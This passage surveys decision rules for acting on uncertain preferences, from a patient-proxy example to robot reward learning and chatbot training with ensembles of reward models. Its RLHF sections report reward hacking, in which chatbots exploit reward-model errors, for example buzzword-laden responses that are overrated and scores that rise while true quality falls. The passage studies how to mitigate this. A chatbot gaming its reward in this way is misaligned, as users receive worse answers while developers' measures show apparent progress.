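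A different limit on the adversary gives a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes for people who are unsure of the probabilities. They score each option by a weighted average of its expected utility on their best estimate and its expected utility in the worst case. The more they trust the estimate, the more weight they give it. Applied to the candidates with equal weights, the rule gives surgery 3, the drug 3.8 and rest 3. This is equivalent to letting the adversary reassign half of the posterior probability.

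In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) let the adversary make any change but charge for it. For each option a, the adversary replaces the posterior p with a distribution q that minimises

E_q[u(a)] + β·KL(q‖p)

Here E_q is the average under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p), which is 0 when q equals p and grows as they become more different. The number β now sets the penalty for changing the posterior and is unrelated to how consistently a person chooses.

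The adversary's best distribution is proportional to p·exp(−u(a)/β), so it shifts probability toward candidates that assign the option low utility. For surgery with β = 10, the odds on u1 fall from 1.5 to 0.55, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Surgery's average utility drops to 3.56. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.21 gives a total of 4.77.

A general formula follows in two steps. Let Z be the posterior average of exp(−u(a)/β), the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Then log(q/p) = −u(a)/β − log Z, so the adversary's payment is −E_q[u(a)] − β·log Z. Adding the expected utility cancels the first term and leaves

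V(a) = −β·log E_p[exp(−u(a)/β)]

This is the entropic rule. It chooses a different treatment at each of these prices:

| β | Surgery | Drug | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **5.88** | 5.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.77 | **5.16** | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 2.46 | **3** |

The values approach the averages as β grows, because the penalty for changing the posterior becomes too large, and they approach the worst cases as β approaches 0, because the penalty disappears.

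Hahami and colleagues considered chatbot developers who train several reward models and have to combine their scores. In one of their examples, eight of ten reward models score a response high and two score it low. Developers had used the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus some multiple of the variance, with little guidance about which to prefer. The entropic rule includes the first two as limits, and it gives the third when the scores follow a bell curve, because V is then exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

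That shortcut can fail badly for other distributions. Surgery has a mean of 6 and a variance of 24, so with β = 10 the shortcut gives 4.8, close to the exact 4.77. With β = 0.5 it gives −18, although surgery is worth at least 0 under both candidates. Hahami and colleagues point out the same problem, but still recommend the shortcut as a default for small groups of reward models, because a few models are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

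All three graded rules choose the drug over a wide middle range:

| Setting | Rest | Drug | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share α in conditional value at risk | below 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| Weight on the average rather than the worst value | below 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Price β in the entropic rule | below 1.1 | 1.1 to 19.7 | above 19.7 |

The proxy still has to choose a value for β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to an existing parameter in chatbot training, which limits how far the trained model can move from the original one. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and that they equate them for simplicity, so the choice isn't based on how reliable the reward models are.

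The mathematics also allows optimism. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula with the signs reversed, β·log E_p[exp(u(a)/β)]. They treat exp(u/β) as the probability that an option counts as optimal and average over the possible utilities. Uncertainty then raises an option's value. With β = 10, surgery gets 7.1 and the drug 6.0. They choose the pessimistic version to stop a chatbot from exploiting errors in its reward model.

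The graded rules also depend on where each candidate utility function places its zero. With settings of 0.5, 0.5 and 10, all three rules choose the drug with the original table, but switch to surgery if we add 10 to every entry in the u2 column. In the entropic rule, adding a positive constant to a candidate has the same effect on the choice as lowering its probability.

### Caution without a common scale

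Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a person's preferences to follow maximin, ranking lotteries by their lowest expected utility across some set of utility functions. One condition is convexity, meaning that someone indifferent between two lotteries likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, base a related model on a preference for hedging, which makes the utility of the outcome less variable. The sets in their model contain probabilities and ways of distorting them instead of utility functions, but the motive is similar.

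In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) instead value each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent across the set of utility functions. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that is exactly as good as the lottery. Someone offered an even chance of $0 or $10,000 might think it is worth anywhere from $3,500 to $4,500. A cautious person would pay at most $3,500 for it.

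Changing the zero or unit of a utility function doesn't change its certainty equivalents, so this rule avoids maximin's problem with scales. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every candidate, so caution can lower the value of a gamble but not of a sure amount.

This can explain a departure from expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. More than half took the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. No single utility function allows both preferences, because the second choice is the first with all the chances of winning divided by four.

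Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with just two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance is $2,904, less than the sure $3,000. For the other pair, the lowest values are $535 for the chance of $4,000 and $530 for the chance of $3,000. The first function gives the lowest value for the 80% chance, and the second gives the lowest values for the other two. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), the same three economists also trace loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them, to caution under uncertainty about which utility function to use. For example, someone unsure whether a mug is worth $4 or $7 to them might pay no more than $4 for it but refuse to sell it for less than $7.

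These results show that caution can describe how people choose, but not that a proxy should choose the same way. A normative argument for caution starts with a person whose preferences meet all the requirements of expected utility except that some pairs of lotteries are unranked. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if this person has to rank every pair, and always prefers a sure amount to a lottery that is not clearly at least as good, they must rank lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalents. The argument is only as strong as the case for resolving doubts in favour of certainty.

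The proxy could use years of healthy life in place of money. For each treatment, the proxy would ask how many years in full health would be exactly as good according to each candidate. Comparing the answers across candidates assumes that ten healthy years would be equally good for the patient under u1 and u2, which may be easier to defend than comparing two columns of bare numbers directly.

### Guaranteeing a result across the feasible set

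A financial adviser who knows only a few of a client's preferences could fit one utility function to them and act on it. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) instead considers every utility function that meets certain criteria, such as ranking some lotteries above others or reflecting risk aversion, and chooses the option with the best worst case over that set. This approach is called preference robust optimisation. According to *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026), Armbruster and Delage worried that a single fitted function could be a risky guide when similar functions are also plausible.

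Suppose the client must choose between a sure $5,000 and a 70% chance of $10,000. The adviser gives $0 a utility of 0 and $10,000 a utility of 1, and assumes that the client is risk-averse or risk-neutral and that an extra dollar is never worth more than twice the average. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 under every candidate. The sure $5,000 has a utility of 0.5 under the worst candidate, which is risk-neutral, and up to 1 under the others. Maximin therefore recommends the gamble.

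Someone who used the lowest certainty equivalent would take the sure amount, because the gamble could be worth as little as $3,500. The recommendation to gamble also depends on fixing the utilities of $0 and $10,000. If the adviser instead fixed the utilities of $0 and $5,000 at 0 and 1, the gamble's expected utility would range from 0.7 to 1.4, and maximin would recommend the sure amount.

Chen and colleagues warn that worst-case decisions can be too conservative when the set of candidate utility functions is large. They prefer to fix this by asking the client more questions. If the client said that $5,000 was better than an 80% chance of $10,000, the utility of $5,000 would have to be at least 0.8, and maximin would recommend the $5,000 on either scale. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* also shrinks the set directly, by narrowing some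 of the intervals in which utilities may lie. This makes the decision less conservative, but it may exclude functions that fit everything the client has said.

A utility function can be used to make predictions as well as to choose between options. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss for each use of a learned reward function and minimise the largest loss over the feasible set. When the function is used to choose a plan, the loss is the gap between the chosen plan and the best one, so their rule becomes minimax regret. When it is used to predict how much someone prefers one plan to another, the loss is the prediction error.

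They define the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use as the smallest loss that can be guaranteed. Skalse and colleagues could determine whether evidence was good enough for a purpose, but this measure also shows how much harm any remaining ambiguity could do. In the earlier example, the patient's error-free ranking of the treatments fitted both u1 and v. If all three treatments are available, the uninformativeness is 0, because surgery is best under both functions. If surgery is available only through the coin-toss trial, the trial's largest regret is 1.5 and the drug's is 2.5, so the proxy should choose the trial and the uninformativeness is 1.5.

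Lazzati and Metelli also simulated a person, Alice, who values three kinds of object by different amounts. Their algorithm had to predict how strongly she preferred one route past the objects to another. Six pieces of feedback left a feasible set in which the difference in value could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback was too weak to establish even which route she preferred. A learner that reported only a single best guess would have hidden this. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary function from the feasible set, as many existing methods do, could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

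Lazzati and Metelli use the largest loss because they have a set of possible rewards but no probability distribution over them. Their argument doesn't show that someone with a posterior should ignore it.

### Which candidates belong in the set?

A guarantee over a set of candidate utility functions offers little protection if the correct one is missing. A single mistaken answer from the client could exclude their true utility function from the set.

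Admitting too many candidates causes the opposite problem. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the patient dreads being left untreated, so that rest is worth 1 and surgery and the drug are each worth 5. The worst values are now 0 for surgery, 2 for the drug and 1 for rest, so maximin recommends the drug instead of rest. It would do the same if the chance were one in a billion, because it ignores probabilities. Averaging at least multiplies an extreme candidate's stakes by its small probability.

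The graded rules differ in how strongly they respond to an unlikely candidate with extreme values. The religious conviction considered earlier had a probability of 0.001 and made surgery worth −10,000, and surgery's average was about −4. Surgery's conditional value at risk with α = 0.5 is about −18, because the adversary can at most double the conviction's probability. The entropic rule with β = 10 gives about −9,931, almost as low as the worst case, because exp(−u/β) grows so quickly as u falls. Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively common, because estimates of the entropic value become unstable.

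One could also drop candidates whose probability is below some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Gärdenfors and Sahlin for uncertain probabilities, in which a person considers only the probability functions that are reliable enough and applies maximin to them. With a threshold of 1%, however, a candidate with a probability of 1.5% would count, while if it were split into two versions with a probability of 0.75% each, both would be dropped. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because splitting a candidate leaves the total probability of each result unchanged.

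The method used to build the set of candidates can matter as much as the decision rule. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, asked AI language models to play hospital staff and patients and to weigh waiting times against workload and cost. In 10 of 16 comparisons for an outpatient clinic and 5 of 6 for an emergency department, guarding against the worst weights led to a different decision than using average weights. But when the models chose between pairs of plans for the emergency department, their choices depended largely on which plan came first, so a hospital that guarded against the worst of these weights might be protecting itself from preferences that nobody has.

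### Options that change the comparison

Minimax regret has the same weakness as the normalisation rules, because adding an option that nobody takes can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose the patient could also enter a hospice, which is worth 0 under u1 and 10 under u2. The regrets under u2 are now 10 for surgery, 8 for the drug and 7 for rest. These are also their largest regrets under either function, and the hospice's largest is 10. Under minimax regret, the proxy should therefore switch from the drug to rest. Maximin still picks rest and averaging still picks surgery.

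A defender of minimax regret can reply that the hospice is relevant because, once it is available, a proxy who chooses the drug risks depriving the patient of much more comfort than before. That worry is reasonable, but it explains only why the drug now looks worse than the hospice under u2. It doesn't explain why the drug should now look worse than rest, since what the patient would gain and lose by getting the drug instead of rest hasn't changed.

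### Changing course after a plan is made

Cautious rules can also recommend a plan and then recommend abandoning it. Suppose a test is equally likely to show that the illness is treatable or untreatable. If it is untreatable, the patient goes to the hospice. If it is treatable, the proxy chooses one of the three treatments. Before the test, the plans have these values:

| Plan if treatable | u1 | u2 | Worst value |
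|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Drug | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Rest | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Before the test, maximin recommends planning for surgery, the better option under u1, because the possibility of the hospice already makes the plan good enough under u2. If the test shows that the illness is treatable, the hospice is ruled out and maximin recommends rest. A proxy who paid a small fee to book the surgery and another to cancel it would end up with rest and two wasted fees, which is worse under both candidates than never having booked. Averaging recommends surgery both before and after the test.

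Minimax regret gives the same answer before and after this test, but it can be inconsistent when the proxy may choose by lottery. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of the drug and a 1/4 chance of surgery has an expected regret of 1.5 under both candidates, which is lower than the drug's largest regret of 2. But if the lottery selects surgery, the largest regret is 3, so by the same rule the proxy should draw again. Hyafil and Boutilier rely on random choices like this to prove that every finite game between regret-minimising players has an equilibrium.

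The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Hammond that people who don't maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or base their choices on something other than consequences. Defenders of rival rules reply either that the argument doesn't apply to their rule or that the result is acceptable. A proxy could, for example, carry out the original plan whatever the test shows. The patient would then have surgery partly because of a hospice stay that can no longer happen, which is hard to justify to the patient. Or the proxy could foresee the change of mind and plan for rest from the start, which saves the fees but gives up the plan that maximin ranked first.

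### When the posterior is missing or unreliable

The case for caution is stronger when nobody can supply sensible probabilities. Hyafil and Boutilier consider a software agent that knows only upper and lower bounds on a good's value to its user. Suppose that a lamp is worth between $20 and $50 to the user and costs $30. Buying it could lose up to $10, while not buying it could forgo a gain of up to $20, so an agent using minimax regret would buy it. The agent would do so at any price below $35, as it would if it averaged over all values from $20 to $50, treating them as equally likely. Under maximin, it would buy only if the price were below $20. Because value is measured in money and the user supplies the bounds, the main objections to minimax regret have little force here.

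A posterior can also be wrong, and searching through many options makes its errors more damaging. Suppose 1,000 chatbot responses are equally good, and a reward model scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, because the search selects it for its error. A correct posterior would already allow for this, so averaging over it would not be systematically too optimistic. Hahami and colleagues consider reward models that lack such a posterior, and stress that a penalty for uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is accurate. If all the reward models share a mistake, they will overrate the same response, and no rule based on their disagreement will penalise it.

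The proxy's posterior is also open to doubt, because it comes from one memory and two guessed likelihoods. If the proxy trusts it only enough to put the probability of u1 between 0.4 and 0.7, they don't need to guard against each candidate as if its probability could be 1. The lowest average in that range is 4 for surgery, 4.4 for the drug and 3 for rest, so a proxy who maximises the lowest average should choose the drug. One who minimises regret should choose surgery, because its average is never more than 0.4 below the best, while the drug's can be 0.8 below. The two kinds of caution still disagree, but the patient loses at most 0.8 in average value under either choice.

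## Do cautious rules work when preferences are learned from data?

The proxy can never find out how the patient would have fared under a different rule. Researchers who test the same rules on robots and chatbots can often compare how well each rule does, because they wrote the correct reward function themselves or use a separate judge in its place.

### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes the reward function with only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so nothing in it reliably steers the robot away from lava when it later comes across some. Inverse reward design treats the function she wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it.

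The method assumes that Alice tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(r̃ | r\*) ∝ exp(β·E[r\*(ξ)])

Here r̃ is the stated reward, r\* is the true one, and ξ is the route that a robot following r̃ would take on the training map. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. This is the logit model of choice again, with reward functions as the options.

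Suppose Alice is choosing between two reward functions, one that keeps the robot on a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. With β = 1, she would write the first with probability 0.88 if the dirt path is worth 2 units more to her, and 0.12 if it is worth 2 units less. Writing the first therefore multiplies the odds that she wants the robot off the grass by about 7.4. It doesn't change the odds that she hates lava rather than likes it, because the training map has no lava and she would be equally likely to write the first either way. For the same reason, a living will written before some device existed is weak evidence about whether the patient would want that device.

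If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing it saves 2 units of time, a robot that averages these values will cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled reward functions from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them.

They first had to choose where to set each function's zero, because maximin's choice depends on it. Setting it at the average behaviour on the training map worked best in their preliminary tests. Picking the worst function separately at each step also worked better than picking one for the whole route, probably because no single sampled function then had to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain.

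In the main test, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each new map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally, even without a lava detector and with only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the software could mistake lava for a target.

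The robot in this experiment was uncertain about what a simulated person wanted. The new maps contained nothing unexpectedly good, so the test could not measure how much the robot lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A better prior might give some of the same protection as the worst-case rule. If unfamiliar terrain were worth −10 half the time, 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, its average value would be −3, and a robot that went by the average would also avoid it.

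### Between the average and the worst case

A vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford to take more risks than a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user set the level of caution. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximises

λ·E[v(π, r)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR[v(π, r)]

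where v is the policy's value under a candidate reward r, E is the posterior average and CVaR is the conditional value at risk. Setting λ to 1 gives averaging, and setting it to 0 ignores everything except the worst part of the posterior. If that part is the worst half, the patient's proxy should choose the drug when λ is below 0.75 and surgery when it is above.

Their first test concerned a factory whose machines wear out. Leaving old parts in place is usually cheap but occasionally extremely expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything, while with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Settings in between slightly reduced average value but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases. The test shows how the rule behaves when costs are uncertain, but it doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

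The second test did involve preferences. A demonstrator walked to an exit over white squares and avoided red ones. From a different corner, the shortest way out crosses red squares, and one demonstration is not enough to tell how bad those are. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a maximin learner and a risk-neutral one, and BROIL did better than both, on average and in the worst 5% of the posterior.

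That comparison favours BROIL, because it scores every method on the posterior that BROIL was built to optimise. Both rival methods are also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour, which made them wander before leaving. The way they handle risk can therefore explain only part of the gap.

The result also depended on which risk BROIL was set to guard against. When that risk was low values, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry penalties too and a long detour would cross many of them. It stayed off red squares entirely when it was set to guard against doing worse than the demonstrator.

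*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and measured success at the actual task. One simulated robot had to collect litter while staying out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons, each between two runs that a person had steered.

| Learner | Litter collected | Steps in the grey border |
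|---|---|---|
| BROIL, λ = 0.8 | **8.4** | **0.1** |
| Posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Imitating the better runs | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Under the posterior mean, being in the white central area was worth about as much as picking up litter, so the robot had little reason to do more than stay there. Under many individual candidates, the white area had negative value, so a cautious robot could not count on earning anything by staying in it.

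Caution didn't reduce performance in the other two comparisons either. A robot arm using the cautious method spent 1.7 steps per episode in a region that the demonstrations had never entered, compared with 13.5 for one using the posterior mean. It also spent slightly more time on its target (102 steps compared with 94.5, though both figures varied a lot between episodes). In an Atari boxing game, the cautious learner landed 23.9 more punches than it took, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7 on the same measure.

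Caution was able to beat averaging at the task itself because averaging is the best policy over many true rewards drawn from the posterior, and each of these experiments had only one. The posterior may also have been inaccurate. The litter and boxing results are for the best λ that Javed and colleagues found, which someone who didn't know the true reward could not have identified in the same way.

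Too much caution did hurt performance in an earlier navigation test. Crossing grey ground was worth 5 units on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. As λ fell, the robot took longer detours and its average return dropped. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases.

### How training exploits a reward model's errors

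A robot with three features can search a posterior directly, but a chatbot has too many possible responses to list, and its developers usually work with a single reward model. In a common method, the chatbot writes several responses to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. For each prompt, the developers subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. They then adjust the chatbot to make the responses that scored above average more likely.

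*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how one inaccurate score can misdirect training. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and a reward model scores four responses. It gives a good response 8 points, but it gives 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The average score is 9, so the adjusted scores are −0.15 for the good response and +1.66 for the bad one, and training makes the good response less likely.

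Selection alone favours overrated responses, as when the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good responses is chosen. But if errors and true quality both followed bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality, and further training would still help. The more serious problem is that training moves the chatbot towards responses unlike those that people compared, where the reward model's errors can be much larger.

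Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in 2023, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recount in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training took the chatbot further from its starting point, its score under the ordinary reward model kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. Developers often limit it by penalising the chatbot for moving away from that starting point, but the penalty also holds back real improvements.

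### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another remedy is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and to distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger tested two rules, one that uses the lowest score in the group and one that uses the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When used to pick the best of many responses, these rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot prevented it without reducing performance. The results held when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

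Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar responses could score unfamiliar ones very differently, which makes an ensemble useful. Ensembles worked better than single models, and the best ensembles had members that differed from the start of pretraining, the stage before they learn from preference data. But the chatbots still exploited errors that all the members shared.

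Suppose five reward models all overrate long answers by 3 points, and each also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the models reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to about 0.45, but neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement removes the 3-point bias, because all five models share it.

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble measures how much the scores depend on chance differences in training, not uncertainty about what people want. If the people who compared the responses favored longer ones too much, every member would learn the same preference, and the members would not disagree about it.

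Wang and colleagues included ensembles in a benchmark of nine training methods. They trained a small chatbot against one reward model and used a larger one to measure its improvement over the original chatbot. Averaging the ensemble gave a peak improvement of 0.94, and subtracting disagreement gave 1.00, while ordinary training reached 1.27. These results contradict Coste and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because comparing peaks doesn't show whether a method prevents a later decline. But they do show that penalizing disagreement can hold back useful learning.

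### Guarding against regret instead of low scores

Wang and colleagues propose applying minimax regret to the chatbot's policy, which determines how often the chatbot gives each response. Suppose the reward model scores three possible responses 3, 2 and 0, and an adversary can change these scores by up to 2 points in total.

| Frequency of the three responses | Worst average score | Largest regret |
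|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | **0.75** |

Maximin chooses each of the top two responses half the time, because the adversary's 2 points can then lower the value of only half the responses it gives. But the first response might be better than its score suggests. If it were worth 5, the even split would fall 1.5 short of the best policy. Minimax regret also accounts for this possibility, so it chooses the first response more often.

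Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, minimax regret gives at least as much true value as maximin, even when its scores are inaccurate. Ranking every response correctly is a demanding condition, since over-optimisation becomes harmful when the chatbot finds bad responses that the reward model ranks above good ones.

In training, the rule adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the chatbot rarely gives. As the chatbot moves away from the original, the reward model becomes less reliable and the adversary's budget grows.

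| Method | Peak improvement under the gold judge |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, growing budget | **1.43** |
| Ordinary training | 1.27 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble mean minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

Maximin lost 38% of the improvement that ordinary training achieved. The best version of minimax regret lost nothing on this measure, but the simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one response in each group, did worse than ordinary training. The choice of rule therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

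Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with a second reward model instead of a group of people. They also used this model to help set the budget and tune the method, so the good results may not carry over to users. The uncertainty they considered was how far the first reward model's scores depart from people's average preference. Disagreement between users has no further effect, because the calculation replaces every possible population with its average reward.

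### When the preferences themselves might shift

A method can also allow for the possibility that future users will have different preferences from the people in the data. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of people who prefer one response to another instead of utilities. These majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 52% to 48%, B beats C by 80% to 20%, and C beats A by 80% to 20%. If the figures for A and B were wrong by a few points, B could in fact beat both A and C.

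Nash learning is an existing method for finding a policy whose responses do well against those of any rival policy. Ahmed and colleagues add an adversary who can change the vote shares within a budget ρ. Reversing the close vote between A and B uses little of the budget, while reversing either of the other votes uses a lot.

They first tried this on 60 small games, each with one close vote and two lopsided ones. Training with the same budget the adversary had in the test improved the worst-case result in every game. It closed 91% to 97% of the gap between ordinary Nash learning and the best achievable result.

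Preparing for larger shifts than actually occurred lowered performance. A policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the adversary's budget was only 0.05 or 0.10. It did worse in all 60 games at 0.05 and better in only a quarter of them at 0.10.

The next experiment came closer to testing uncertainty about whose preferences count. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write eight continuations for each of 8,000 prompts based on film reviews. They defined three groups of annotators, who favoured thorough, concise or balanced writing, and varied each group's share of the vote. At every combination of budgets they tested, the cautious policy beat the ordinary one under at least 77% of the altered vote shares, averaged over the prompts. Any preference share of 50% or more counted as a win, so these figures don't measure how much better the responses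 were. More caution did not help here either. For small shifts, the win rate fell from 98.6% with the smallest training budget to 93.4% with the largest.

Finally, they trained a chatbot to summarise posts and had three language models from other developers judge the cautious version against the ordinary one. With two training budgets, this gave six comparisons. The cautious version won 58% to 73% of the time in five comparisons and 49% in the sixth. Neither budget was best for every judge.

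Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, these tests concern uncertainty about preferences, but the preferences were artificial. Scoring rules stood in for the three annotator groups, and language models judged the summaries.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

A cautious rule that relies on an estimate of uncertainty can go wrong if the estimate is poor. Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of likely ratings for each response instead of a single score. They then adjust the width of the ranges until about 90% of the ratings held back from training fall inside. A wide range is supposed to indicate an unreliable score.

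During chatbot training, they would multiply each response's influence by

s² / (s² + n²)

where s² is the variance due to real differences in quality and n² is the variance due to noise, which they estimate from the width of the range. With s² = 9 and n² = 81, a response would keep only a tenth of its influence. In the example of the brief tip, this would stop the overrated response from dominating the update.

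Pan and colleagues tested the predictions on three sets of ratings. For the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges, the predicted scores explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best rival on each set. The ranges therefore help to identify reliable scores, though the gains are small. These results come from fixed data, so they don't establish how the reweighting would affect chatbot training, and Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of that to future work. They also acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if training takes the chatbot far from the data used to adjust the ranges, which is when over-optimisation becomes a danger.

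The width of a range measures the spread of ratings, which mixes several kinds of uncertainty. If half the raters love a joke and half hate it, the range will be wide even if the model has enough data to predict the split exactly. Giving the joke less influence would make the chatbot avoid controversial responses, whether or not their scores were wrong.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty about a reward model's fit when preference data are limited. Two use ensembles, one repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model, and one computes an approximate posterior over the final layer's weights. Each gives a response a score with a margin of error. If one response scores 2 ± 0.5 and another 1 ± 0.3, the intervals don't overlap, so the prediction that the first is better counts as confident. The comparison rewards confident predictions when they are right and penalises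 them when they are wrong.

The approximate posterior did best in most settings, but one of the ensembles beat it on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most. Methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged did much better when that model had already learned to predict preferences. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

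They left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates on their own, so the ranking doesn't show which method would best prevent over-optimisation or how much that method would reduce performance. More comparisons would normally narrow all four kinds of estimate, even if everyone making the comparisons had missed the same hidden error message.

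## What if two options cannot be ranked at all?

The methods so far treat u1 and u2 as rival accounts of what the patient wants, at most one of which is correct. But the patient may care about both a long life and comfort without having settled how much of one to give up for the other. Both functions would then describe the patient, so the posterior of 0.6 for u1 would not be the probability of anything. Surgery might be neither better nor worse than rest, nor equally good.

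### Missing rankings and unknown ones

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't decide when offered a fifth matchstick. If she were indifferent to the first trade, she would accept the second, because she prefers five matchsticks to four. Her indecision about both offers therefore can't consistently be treated as indifference.

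If a small improvement to one of two options doesn't settle someone's choice, the options weren't exactly tied, but she may not know which is better. For example, if she knows that one of two careers is far better but not which, a small rise in one salary won't help her choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "epistemicists" for philosophers who think ignorance is always the explanation. On their view, every pair of options has a ranking, so a person can assign probabilities to the possible rankings and average as before. Others hold that it is vague which option is better, or that the options can't be compared. Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

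The proxy's next step depends on who is right, because more evidence about the patient could reveal a ranking only if one exists.

### Better under every utility function

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. A single utility function can still give the higher number to whichever option such a person prefers, but a higher number doesn't always mean the person prefers that option. If surgery gets 5 and rest gets 3, the patient may prefer surgery or may have no preference. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which needed either a stronger continuity condition or preferences defined by finitely many linear functions.

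Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this loss of information by using a set of utility functions, U:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) under every u in U

Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences have such a representation if the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does, and the preferences meet the standard conditions other than completeness. With u1 and u2 in the set, no two of the three treatments can be ranked. A second drug that caused more nausea and was worth 7 under u1 and 1 under u2 would be worse than the first drug, which is worth 8 and 2.

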